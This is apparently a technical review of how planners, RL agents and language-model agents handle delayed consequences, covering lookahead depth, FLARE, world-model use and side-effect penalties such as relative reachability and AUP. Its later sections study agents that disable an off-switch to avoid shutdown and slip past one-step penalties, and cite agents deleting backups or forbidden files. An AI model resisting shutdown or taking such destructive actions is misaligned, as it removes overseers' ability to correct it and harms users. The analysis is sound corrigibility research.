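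A terminal value can be far from correct and still lead to good choices if it ranks states in the right order. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) illustrates this with a chain of ten states in which the best policy at γ = 0.9 always moves right. The paper halves the discount factor to 0.45 and compensates by adding part of the estimated value of the next state to each reward. The lower discount factor shortens the horizon gradually instead of cutting it off, but the estimate serves the same purpose as a terminal value. If the estimate is zero everywhere, the agent becomes myopic and stops following the best policy. If the estimate is the true values of that myopic policy, the agent still fails to find the best one. It succeeds with the values of a policy that moves at random, even though the random policy collects less reward from the starting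 state than the myopic one. The random policy's values rise and fall along the chain in much the same way as the optimal values, and the agent needs that pattern to choose a direction.

### Depths of 1, 5 and 9 in a shielded agent

Banerjee and colleagues tested how planning depth and a learned terminal value work together. A standard shield responds to a dangerous action by switching to the backup policy, which often just stops the agent. They replaced this response with a planner that looks for a safe way to continue the task. The planner adds up the discounted rewards of the next few steps and uses the agent's learned Q-value as the terminal value. It considers only plans in which the backup policy could bring the agent to safety from every state.

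The comparison of depths used the hardest simulated task. The goal lies inside two thick circular walls, one within the other, each with a small opening that rotates around the goal. The agent controls its acceleration and has to pass through both openings without touching a wall. With a depth of 5, it earned much more reward than with a depth of 1 and triggered the shield far less often. With a depth of 9, it reached good performance sooner than with a depth of 5, but it eventually performed equally well with either.

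The difference between depths 5 and 9 disappeared as training progressed, which fits the idea that a good terminal value can make up for limited depth. Early in training, while the Q-values were still poor, Banerjee and colleagues saw agents pass through the openings but fail to reach the centre reliably. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth. The agent learns from the actions the planner chooses, so a deeper planner also changes the data used to train the terminal value. The experiment also does not measure how often a shallow planner causes late harm, because the shield rules out unsafe states at every depth and the results differed in how well the agent made progress.

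Searching deeper takes much more computation. The planner considered ten candidate actions in each state it expanded, so a complete search would cover 100,000 action sequences at depth 5 and a billion at depth 9. In practice it expanded only 100 states per decision, which took 0.4 seconds on average. Banerjee and colleagues found that the number of expansions needed to reach ten states at a given depth grew roughly exponentially between depths 2 and 9.

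### When a longer window stops paying

In some tasks, most of that extra computation would be wasted. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated batteries that earn money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Every three hours, the program controlling the battery received a new price forecast, computed the most profitable schedule for a window of fixed length, and carried out only the first three hours of that schedule. The program used no terminal value, so it assigned no value to energy left in the battery at the end of the window. With a short window, it would not buy electricity to sell after the window closed, no matter how high the later price was.

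Given exact future prices, the program's profit rises as the lookahead window gets longer and then levels off. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues call the window length where this plateau begins the "effective planning horizon", which differs from the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). Profit levels off because the battery has limited capacity, so prices beyond the time it needs to fill and empty have little effect on what it should do now. The plateau begins at a shorter window for a battery that can fill and empty in an hour than for one that needs a day.

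With imperfect forecasts, profit can also fall when the window becomes too long. The program treats each forecast as certain, but the simulated forecast errors are larger for hours further ahead, so a long window leads it to act on prices that never occur. The table shows the most profitable window in hours for one set of simulated prices, modelled on Estonia's day-ahead electricity market. It gives forecast errors relative to a level close to that of real forecasts in that market.

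| Hours to empty the battery at full power | Error × 0.1 | Error × 1 | Error × 3 | Error × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 26 | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 28 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 24 | 28 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

At the lowest error level, revenue was within about 5 per cent of what perfect forecasts would allow. The best window clearly tends to shorten as forecast error grows, but individual entries are less reliable. Each comes from two weeks of simulated prices, and some of the longest windows earned only marginally more than much shorter ones. In a few of the other price series, the best window was slightly longer when the error was larger.

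The plateau suggests choosing k by increasing it until the results stop improving. This works for a battery because its capacity limits how long a decision continues to matter, but it would fail in the shortcut example. If the loss arrives after 20 steps and the first step is irreversible, the agent's total is −9 for every k from 1 to 20 and jumps to 0 at k = 21. A designer who tried depths of 5, 10 and 15 would get the same total each time and could conclude that looking further ahead makes no difference.

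## Short-sighted choices in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has no lookahead depth or discount factor when it acts, unlike a planner, whose designer chooses a lookahead depth. The agent is a program that sends a language model the task and a record of events so far, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the record, and repeats. If developers trained the model by reinforcement learning, they may have discounted rewards during training, but the agent does not discount them when it chooses an action. Whether a loss many steps later affects its choice depends on what the model has learned and what it writes before the agent acts.

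### What the horizon of such an agent could mean

People use "horizon" for several properties of these agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, distinguishes between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the memory that persists between steps or sessions. These can vary independently. For example, an agent with a short context can get through a long task by summarising its earlier steps. None of the three shows whether the agent would notice a loss that comes 20 steps after its action.

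Some researchers look for planning inside the model. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tests how well a model's internal state predicts the next eight tokens (words or parts of words) of its written reasoning. For each of the next two tokens, the five most likely predictions included the correct one more than half the time, and accuracy generally fell after that. Predicting further ahead worked only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) applies a similar method over longer distances. It uses regression on the internal state to predict numbers the model writes up to 58 numbers later, and takes the quality of the fit at each distance as a measure of how strongly the model plans.

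*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures how many steps of a simple graph search a model can carry out in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Fine-tuning increased the depth from three steps to only four or five, in GPT-4o and in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 reached seven with only a few examples in its prompt.

These numbers are not lookahead depths in the sense of k, because a token is usually only part of an action. An agent that writes before it acts can also work through consequences one at a time, with a new forward pass for each token.

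A behavioural test avoids this problem. An experimenter could offer an agent the shortcut with different delays and losses and record when it switches to the detour. If larger losses deter the agent at longer delays, it behaves as if it discounted future losses. If it ignores any loss beyond a certain delay, however large, it behaves like a planner with a fixed lookahead depth. The agent may fit neither pattern, since rewording the task could change which consequences the model considers.

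### Traps at the first step

Wang and colleagues, who proved the worst-case bound for truncated lookahead, also tested how often agents make a first move that looks good but ruins the rest of the task. Their agents answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links entities such as people, films and places. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent moves from the film to the director, then to the birthplace.

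The questions came from three existing sets. Most questions in WebQSP need one or two moves, those in ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) typically need two to four, and GrailQA emphasises more complex combinations of facts. For each question, the agent received a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, and no move had a random result, so failures could not be due to missing information or bad luck.

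Wang and colleagues built the traps from the graph, without running an agent. They gave each possible first move a local score for how promising it looked by itself, then checked what remained possible afterwards. A move counted as a trap if it had one of the highest local scores but made the answer unreachable, or much further away than another move would have. At least one other first move always left a path to the answer.

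They compared four strategies:

- **Single step** takes the move with the highest local score.
- **Beam search** keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total local scores and takes its next move from the best one.
- **Lookahead** simulates each candidate move and one further move (k = 2), then adds up the local scores.
- **FLARE**, the method they propose, simulates paths of up to three moves, scores each path as a whole and uses the scores to revise its estimate of the first move.

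The table gives the results across the three question sets. An error is a move that leaves every optimal path.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Still reached the answer after a first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

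Simulating just one more move cut the trap rate by more than half, whereas considering more paths with beam search increased it. Beam search ranks paths by the same local scores that make the traps attractive. Wang and colleagues prove this weakness using a case with more attractive wrong moves than the beam can hold. With nine such moves and a beam of eight, the search drops the correct move at the first step and can't return to it.

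On WebQSP, beam search chose a trap 69.9 per cent of the time, yet it answered at least 77 per cent of the questions correctly with every model. Presumably the trap rates cover only questions for which a trap existed, or the agents sometimes found the right answer without following a valid path.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the first move causes the later failures by forcing agents to begin with either a correct move or a trap. The strategies performed equally well after a correct move, and all of them failed after a trap. The paper gives no success rates for this experiment. The failures are partly built into the test, because no strategy can succeed once a trap has made the answer unreachable. The equal performance after a correct move is more informative, since it suggests that the strategies differ mainly in how they choose the first move. But the task takes only one to four moves,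 so a correct first move already solves much of the problem. A longer task could contain more traps, and the strategies might differ in how well they avoid those too.

### How FLARE looks ahead

FLARE stands for Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, and replans after each step as in receding-horizon control. For every real move, it does the following:

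1. A language model proposes up to eight moves from the current state, and later from each new state that the search reaches.
2. FLARE simulates a path of up to three moves. Along the way it favours moves that have scored well and moves that it has rarely tried.
3. A language model compares simulated paths and gives each one a score as a whole. If a new path closely resembles an earlier one, FLARE reuses the earlier score.
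4. FLARE credits the score to every move on the path. The value of a move, Q(s, a), is the average score of the simulated paths that contain it.
5. After 16 simulations, the agent makes the first move with the highest value, observes the result and starts again.

In step 2, FLARE picks the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + 1.4 · √( ln N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) ),

where N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the state and N(s, a) is the number that tried this move. Suppose that after eight simulations move A has an average score of 0.7 from six tries and move B has 0.5 from two. The formula gives 1.46 for A and 1.67 for B, so FLARE simulates B next. When it chooses the real move, it compares only the averages.

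FLARE answered more questions correctly than the other strategies on all three question sets. Averaged over four models and two agent frameworks, accuracy on CWQ was 59.8 per cent with the single-step strategy, 66.5 with lookahead and 71.8 with FLARE. On GrailQA, the figures were 76.5, 81.6 and 87.8 respectively. In five of six comparisons, the smallest model, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, did better with FLARE than GPT-4o did with the single-step strategy.

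Wang and colleagues attribute FLARE's advantage over lookahead to carrying the results of whole paths back to the first move. Their comparison can't isolate this effect, because FLARE also simulates one more move, searches a tree instead of continuing greedily, and has a language model judge complete paths instead of adding up local scores.

FLARE still simulates only a limited number of moves. In the shortcut example, three simulated moves include the loss only if d is at most 2. If the loss comes later, avoiding it depends on the language model that scores the paths. If that model predicts that a damaged cable will eventually fail, it can give the path a low score, which then serves as a terminal value. Otherwise FLARE takes the shortcut.

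### Whether step-by-step reasoning is greedy

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not planning, because an agent that reasons step by step commits to whatever looks best locally. They partly assume this by defining a reasoning agent as one that always takes the action with the highest local score. They prove that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly by first fixing the scores and then placing a large reward behind the action with the lower score. This works against any scores, even ones that predict later rewards well in most environments. If the scores equaled the environment's optimal Q-values, however, always choosing the highest would be the best policy. The proof therefore shows that no scores fixed in advance are right in every environment, but it does not show whether a language model's preferences ignore the future.

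The graph experiments don't settle this either, because the single-step strategy is greedy by design. A model that reasons freely before it acts could look ahead by writing down where each move would lead. The experiments also used LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and developers have since trained models to reason at much greater length before they answer.

The evidence that fits the conclusion least well comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which some plausible actions make the goal unreachable. Wang and colleagues report these success rates:

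| Agent | Success |
|---|---|
| ReAct, which writes its reasoning before each action | 61.3% |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
| ReAct with tree search, but committed to its full plan | 73.5% |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 77.4% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

The evaluation used 200 tasks, so the gap of 0.4 points between the last two agents is less than one task. Wang and colleagues say the trained policy has only partial lookahead, and it builds no search tree when it acts. It may have learned to avoid the traps during training, which can carry late outcomes back to early actions much as Bellman updates do. The results are therefore good evidence that a purely local score leads agents into traps, but much weaker evidence that agents need explicit search to avoid them.

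### Agents that make poor use of a simulator

If agents overlook consequences because they can't predict them, an accurate simulator should help. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, using nine models that process both images and text. At each step, the agent could either carry out an action or try it in a world model, a simulator that predicts the next state without changing the real one. The four interactive tasks included controlling a robot arm and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. In these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

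The table shows average results for five of the models.

| Model | Attempts with at least one simulation | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |

Access to the simulator lowered the average success of six models, made no difference to one and helped only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, by a percentage point or two. GPT-5 gained more on individual tasks, such as Sokoban, where its success rose from 6 to 14 per cent. Requiring a simulation before every action lowered average success further on every task. GPT-5 never used the simulator on questions about images, for which the simulator was a video generator.

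Agents that used the simulator often kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Attempts with more simulations succeeded less often, although this may be partly because harder tasks prompt more of them. Qian and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it.

The experiment is less informative about delayed effects because each simulation in Qian and colleagues' procedure starts from the real current state and returns only the next one. The agent can't try a second action from a predicted state. A delivery robot that used such a simulator before driving over a cable would see itself on the far side with the cable intact, and would miss any damage that appeared later. The study shows that agents make poor use of accurate short-term predictions, which is a separate problem from missing a loss many steps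 later.

### Predicting the outcome before every action

If an agent's program runs a simulation at every step, the agent doesn't have to decide when to simulate. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of receding-horizon control that samples many possible trajectories and gives more weight to those with better predicted outcomes. A language model proposes up to eight actions and predicts what the agent would observe after each one. An evaluator then rates each outcome for progress and risk and gives it a score C between 0 and 100, where lower is better. Each action's weight is proportional to exp(−C/10), so if two actions have scores of 10 and 40, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05. In a final call, the model chooses an action, usually the one with the highest weight.

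The agent predicts only one step ahead, even though the paper's title refers to paths. Predicting a single step keeps the system simple and limits the resources it uses. A delayed effect can count against an action only if the evaluator infers it from the immediate outcome.

With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the method solved 65.7 per cent of 134 ALFWorld tasks in a single attempt, while ReAct solved 20.1 per cent. On 90 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple experiments, the method solved 46.7 per cent and ReAct 31.1 per cent. The advantage was smaller with GPT-5.4-mini, and with Qwen3.5-9B the method did slightly worse than ReAct on ScienceWorld. The ALFWorld figures are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who used other models and a different set-up.

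Comparing alternatives accounts for only a small part of the gain. When the agent proposed a single action per step, it still solved 60.4 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld and 43.3 per cent in ScienceWorld. With eight proposals, it solved about seven more tasks in ALFWorld and three more in ScienceWorld, but with two proposals it did slightly worse than with one.

The agent also keeps a memory of earlier attempts, but this doesn't explain most of the ALFWorld gain either. Without memory, the agent still solved 56.7 per cent of those tasks, far more than ReAct. The remaining difference could come from seeing a predicted outcome before acting, or simply from the additional reasoning, and the experiments do not separate these two effects. Lu and colleagues measured 6.7 seconds per step for their method and 0.5 for ReAct.

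### Foresight, memory and execution

An agent can fail at a long task even if it foresees every consequence. If each step succeeds with probability 0.98 and one failed step ruins the task, the agent completes 85 per cent of 8-step tasks but only 36 per cent of 50-step tasks.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied where and why agents fail at long tasks. It measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 in a web shop, for example, takes at least 8. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one, then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet on them. Success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came early for web tasks and later for database and operating-system tasks. Performance on simulated robot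 tasks got much worse after even a small extension.

A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories, which can overlap. On a sample of 40 failed attempts, its labels agreed closely with those of a human annotator (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Two human experts agreed with each other less closely (κ = 0.61).

The paper's examples include quite different kinds of failure. In a database migration, an agent deletes the backup before the data has finished transferring, and when the migration fails there is nothing left to restore. The deletion did no harm at the time, so this is a failure to foresee a delayed effect. Another agent, told not to modify sensitive system files, later runs a script that deletes one, although the instruction is still in its context. That is a failure of memory or attention. A third issues a command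 that the system refuses, overlooks the error message and continues as if the command had worked, which is a failure of execution.

Planning errors, forgotten instructions and limited memory accounted for a substantial part of the failures. But "planning error" covers any bad choice or ordering of steps, including those that cause harm immediately, so we can't infer from its share how often agents missed a delayed effect.

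Other tests try to isolate one ability. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated planning separately from execution and found systematic weaknesses in long-horizon planning across 12 models. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent that knows beforehand what it has to do remembers to do it at the right time during a simulated week, while it is busy with something else.

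More recent models can recognise a problem and still respond badly to it. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a supply-chain simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed in week 16 that a port was congested. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, yet it ordered nothing because it counted 104 units in transit as sufficient supply. Those units were stuck behind the same congestion. In 87 per cent of the runs in which freight rates spiked, GPT-5.4 never locked in a rate, although it named the spikes in its written reasons. Neither case shows how far ahead a loss can be and still change the model's choice.

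### Completing a long task and foreseeing late harm

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. This is different from a planning horizon, because a model with a time horizon of four hours may complete a four-hour programming task by making small changes, running tests and correcting errors as they appear, without having to foresee anything far ahead.

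Some long tasks require foresight. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated company and have to make large investments that pay back only much later. A good score is evidence that an agent considers delayed consequences, at least when they affect its score.

A side effect may not affect the score at all. Suppose a delivery robot works for eight hours and damages a cable in the first hour by taking a shortcut over it. If the evaluation counts only deliveries, the shortcut improves the robot's result, and a model with a longer time horizon might complete more deliveries after damaging the cable. To find out whether the robot foresees such damage, an evaluator has to score the damage separately and keep observing long enough for it to appear. If the evaluation ends with the last delivery and the cable fails that night, the damage score will be zero.

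## Why side-effect penalties miss delayed effects, and how rollouts catch them

If the task reward doesn't cover a kind of damage, the agent's only reason to avoid it may be a side-effect penalty. Krakovna and colleagues divide such a penalty into two parts that designers can choose separately. The baseline is the state used for comparison, and the deviation measure is a formula for how much the agent's actual state differs from it. On every step, the agent receives

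task reward − β · (deviation of the new state from the baseline),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Depending on these choices, the agent may pay for a delayed effect in full, in part or not at all.

### Two ways to measure a change

A simple deviation measure penalizes the agent according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline. This measure doesn't distinguish small damage from large. An agent can't return to the baseline after breaking either one vase or a hundred, so it gets the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases.

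Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which looks at every state the agent might want to get to. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability R(x; y) is γ^N, and if there is no route it is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

average of max( R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0 ).

Suppose a world has 100 states, and breaking a vase cuts the agent off from 40 of them that it could otherwise have reached in five steps. With γ = 0.99, each of these had a reachability of 0.95, so the penalty is 0.38. Breaking a second vase would cut off more states and increase the penalty.

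Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed, uses reward functions in place of states. For each auxiliary reward function i, it compares the auxiliary value of the action with that of the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |.

The auxiliary reward functions can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers intended. In the experiments, five random functions were enough.

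AUP penalizes increases in auxiliary value as well as decreases, whereas relative reachability penalizes only decreases. An agent that expects humans to shut it down can raise its auxiliary values by escaping, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalizing increases can also discourage the agent from making improvements that people want.

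The size of a Q-value depends on the units of the reward and on γ, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total auxiliary value of doing nothing:

AUP reward = task reward − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op).

If an action lowers every auxiliary value by a quarter, the ratio is 0.25, and with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.17. An action that ends the episode reduces all auxiliary values to zero, so the ratio is 1 and the penalty is λ. In most of the test worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal and receives a reward of 1. Finishing the task is therefore worth 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

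### Three baselines

The baseline in the AUP formula is a world where the agent does nothing on the current step. Researchers adopted it after two simpler baselines caused problems.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Unwanted behaviour it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent started | Interference: the agent stops changes that it did not cause |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent undoes its own useful work |
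| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action | Neither of these |

Krakovna and colleagues built a small world to test for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt, because eating is irreversible and they would have been penalized if the customer had eaten the sushi. With the other two baselines, agents left the dish alone.

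In a second world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent receives a reward of 50 for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase is broken in the comparison world, so the agent is penalized on every later step for the difference between an intact vase and a broken one. Agents with the discounted relative reachability penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Agents with an undiscounted penalty only for decreases in reachability left it off the belt, because taking the vase off is reversible and therefore incurred no penalty.

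The stepwise inaction baseline removes the agent's reason for offsetting. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, and never penalizes doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), a later work on agents that imagine the consequences of their actions for others, adopts this baseline for the same two reasons and also penalizes only negative effects. But because the penalty is applied only when the agent acts, it may miss damage that has not yet appeared.

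### The off-switch example

Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that enters a permanent shutdown state unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is not shut down. If it disables the switch at step 1, it runs forever, which has a value of 1/(1−γ). They give the value of waiting at step 1 as γ/(1−γ), so the penalty for disabling the switch is

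1/(1−γ) − γ/(1−γ) = 1.

If the penalty for disabling the switch were measured against actual shutdown, which has an auxiliary value of 0, it would be 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.996, the discount factor used in the experiments, that is 250, but the agent is penalized for a change of only 1.

Even 1 is too high by their own definition of the reward. The agent is still running while it waits at step 1, so it earns 1 on that step too, and the two values are equal. Their figure would be right if the reward started only once the agent had disabled the switch. The point of the example holds with either figure, and the calculations below use theirs because it is more favourable to the penalty.

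Scaling does not help. Dividing the penalty of 1 by the value of waiting gives (1−γ)/γ, which shrinks as γ rises:

| γ | One-step penalty | Penalty compared with shutdown | One-step penalty after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 0.111 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 0.010 |
| 0.996 | 1 | 250 | 0.004 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

A designer who raises γ so that the auxiliary values take more of the future into account therefore makes this penalty weaker.

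We can estimate the effect on the agent's choice by ignoring the small penalties for moving around. With λ = 0.67, reaching the goal yields 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. The penalty for disabling the switch is only 0.67 × 0.004, or about 0.003, so the agent disables it and goes to the goal. If disabling the switch were compared with shutdown, the scaled penalty would be 250/249, or about 0.67 after multiplying by λ. The total would then be −0.34, so the agent would accept being shut down.

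### Harm the agent could still prevent

The Q-value of waiting is the value of doing nothing for one step and then doing whatever is best for the auxiliary reward. At step 2, the best action for nearly any auxiliary reward is to disable the switch. The penalty therefore compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later, which have nearly the same value.

If the agent waited until step 2 to disable the switch, doing nothing at that step would lead to shutdown, so the one-step penalty would be about as large as it should be. The agent avoids this penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier than it needs to.

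This also explains why a one-step comparison catches some delayed harm. Suppose the delivery robot drives over the cable, which will fail 20 steps later, and one auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step on which the cable works. With γ = 0.99 and no way to repair the cable, this auxiliary value drops from 100 to 18 as soon as the robot drives over it. Because accurate Q-values include later losses, the penalty is 82 even though the cable still works.

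Now suppose the robot carries a repair kit and could mend the cable at any time before it fails. A robot rewarded for keeping the cable intact would mend it, so the auxiliary value stays at 100 and the penalty is 0. The actual robot is rewarded only for deliveries and never mends it. The penalty misses the damage because auxiliary values measure what the agent could still achieve, not what it will actually do.

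The vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt gets past the penalty in a similar way. The stepwise inaction baseline gives these comparisons:

| Moment | Actual state | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent puts the vase on the belt | Intact, on the belt | Intact, off the belt |
| One step later | Intact, on the belt | Intact, on the belt |
| Two steps later | Broken | Broken |

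Only the first row contains a difference, and it is small as long as the agent could still take the vase off. After that, the agent does nothing, which is also what the baseline assumes, so the baseline includes the broken vase by the time it breaks.

Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing an auxiliary measure that changes as soon as the agent acts. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies a single-round off-switch game. One of his measures is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty compares the agent's expectation of this measure before and after its action. Disabling the switch immediately changes the expectation from 1 to 0, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by acting early.

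This works because the designers know in advance that the switch matters. Nayebi also includes a more general penalty based on AUP, which averages such changes over several measures of the state. A single round has no later step in which damage could appear. But if designers used the same one-step comparison in a longer task, a measure of whether the vase is intact would stay at 1 while the vase travelled along the belt.

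### Inaction rollouts

A more general remedy is to simulate an inaction rollout, the future in which the agent does nothing after the action. The penalty compares two rollouts, one from the state after the action and one from the baseline. Two steps into the first rollout, the vase on the belt is broken, while in the second it is still intact. In the off-switch example, the agent keeps running in the first rollout and shuts down in the second. The penalty now applies to the action that set the harm in motion.

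Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at one later step. Turner's essay *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes a version in which the agent compares its auxiliary values after disabling the switch and then waiting four steps with its values after only waiting, for five steps. By the end of the second rollout, the agent can no longer prevent the shutdown, so its auxiliary value is 0 and the comparison shows the full gap of 250.

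The auxiliary values at the end of the rollout cover everything after it, so the simulation only has to continue past the last step at which the agent could have prevented the damage, even if the damage comes later. For the off-switch, that takes two steps. Replanning with a fixed lookahead depth has the same requirement.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts at every later step and give distant steps less weight. For an auxiliary reward or a target state with value V, they define the rollout value of a state s as

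RV(s) = (1−γ) · [ V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + … ],

where s₀ is s itself and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing. The weights add up to 1, so RV(s) is a weighted average of V along the rollout. The penalty applies the deviation measure to the rollout values of the current state and the baseline.

In a deterministic world, there is no need to add up the whole series for each state separately. Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. Taking the first term out of the sum gives

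RV(s) = (1−γ)V(s) + γ · (1−γ) · [ V(s₁) + γV(s₂) + … ].

The expression after the first γ is the rollout value of s₁, which is I(s), so

RV(s) = (1−γ)V(s) + γRV(I(s)).

Krakovna and colleagues print a slightly different recursion: (1−γ) · [ V(s) + γRV(I(s)) ]. This multiplies the later rollout value by an extra factor of 1−γ, which doesn't follow from their definition. If V is always 1, the definition gives a rollout value of 1, but at γ = 0.99 the printed recursion gives about 0.01.

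The extra factor would defeat the purpose of the rollout. The printed formula multiplies the weight by γ(1−γ) at each further step, which is 0.0099 when γ = 0.99. A state two steps ahead would then count about a ten-thousandth as much as the present one, instead of 98 per cent as much, and the breaking vase would count for almost nothing. This may only be a misprint, since the formula doesn't show what the program computed.

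The two forms treat delay differently. Suppose V is 1 while the agent can still save the vase and 0 once it is broken. If the vase breaks d steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the discounted sum gives a penalty of γ^d.

| Delay until the vase breaks, in steps | Comparison after 9 steps | Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |
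| 500 | 0 | 0.007 |

Krakovna and colleagues describe the single comparison as simple to compute, but say it misses effects that occur after the chosen step. A fixed lookahead depth has the same kind of cut-off, whereas the discounted sum gives later steps gradually less weight. The single comparison can also miss a temporary effect. If the agent blocks a doorway for five steps, the doorway may be clear again by the time of the comparison, but the discounted sum includes those five steps. The discounted sum has a smaller weakness, which is that an effect that first raises a value and later lowers it can partly cancel out before the penalty takes the difference.

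### Testing the parts of the penalty

Turner and colleagues tested AUP and several altered versions of it in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner, from which the agent can't get it out again.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling the off-switch.
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
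- **Interference:** stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions, and a model-free agent learned their Q-values over 6,000 episodes. This agent, Model-free AUP, used the one-step comparison. The other versions with a penalty, the nine-step planners, computed it by simulating an action followed by no-ops up to step 9 and using the auxiliary values at that step. All the AUP versions used λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996. This γ had worked well in a separate test of discount factors.

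An agent passes if it achieves the best possible outcome. In Correction, it has to leave the switch alone, even though it will then never reach its goal.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP (one-step comparison) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
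| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The four penalised agents that failed Correction did so for two reasons. Model-free AUP hardly penalises disabling the switch, as in the worked example. The starting-state baseline uses the auxiliary values from the start, which are also high because the agent could still disable the switch then, so a rollout after the action doesn't reveal a gap. Relative reachability and the decreases-only version do compare the action with shutdown, but avoiding shutdown raises the agent's values, and neither penalises increases. Catching this delayed effect required both a suitable comparison and a penalty for increases.

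The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rollouts. AUP with rollouts was a planner and Model-free AUP was a learner, so the two differed in more than their penalties, and no planner in the comparison combined the stepwise baseline with a one-step penalty. The calculation in the worked example is better evidence. It shows that under a one-step penalty, disabling the switch remains worthwhile for any λ up to about 0.996. Turner and colleagues found that the model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, when it also stopped finishing its tasks.

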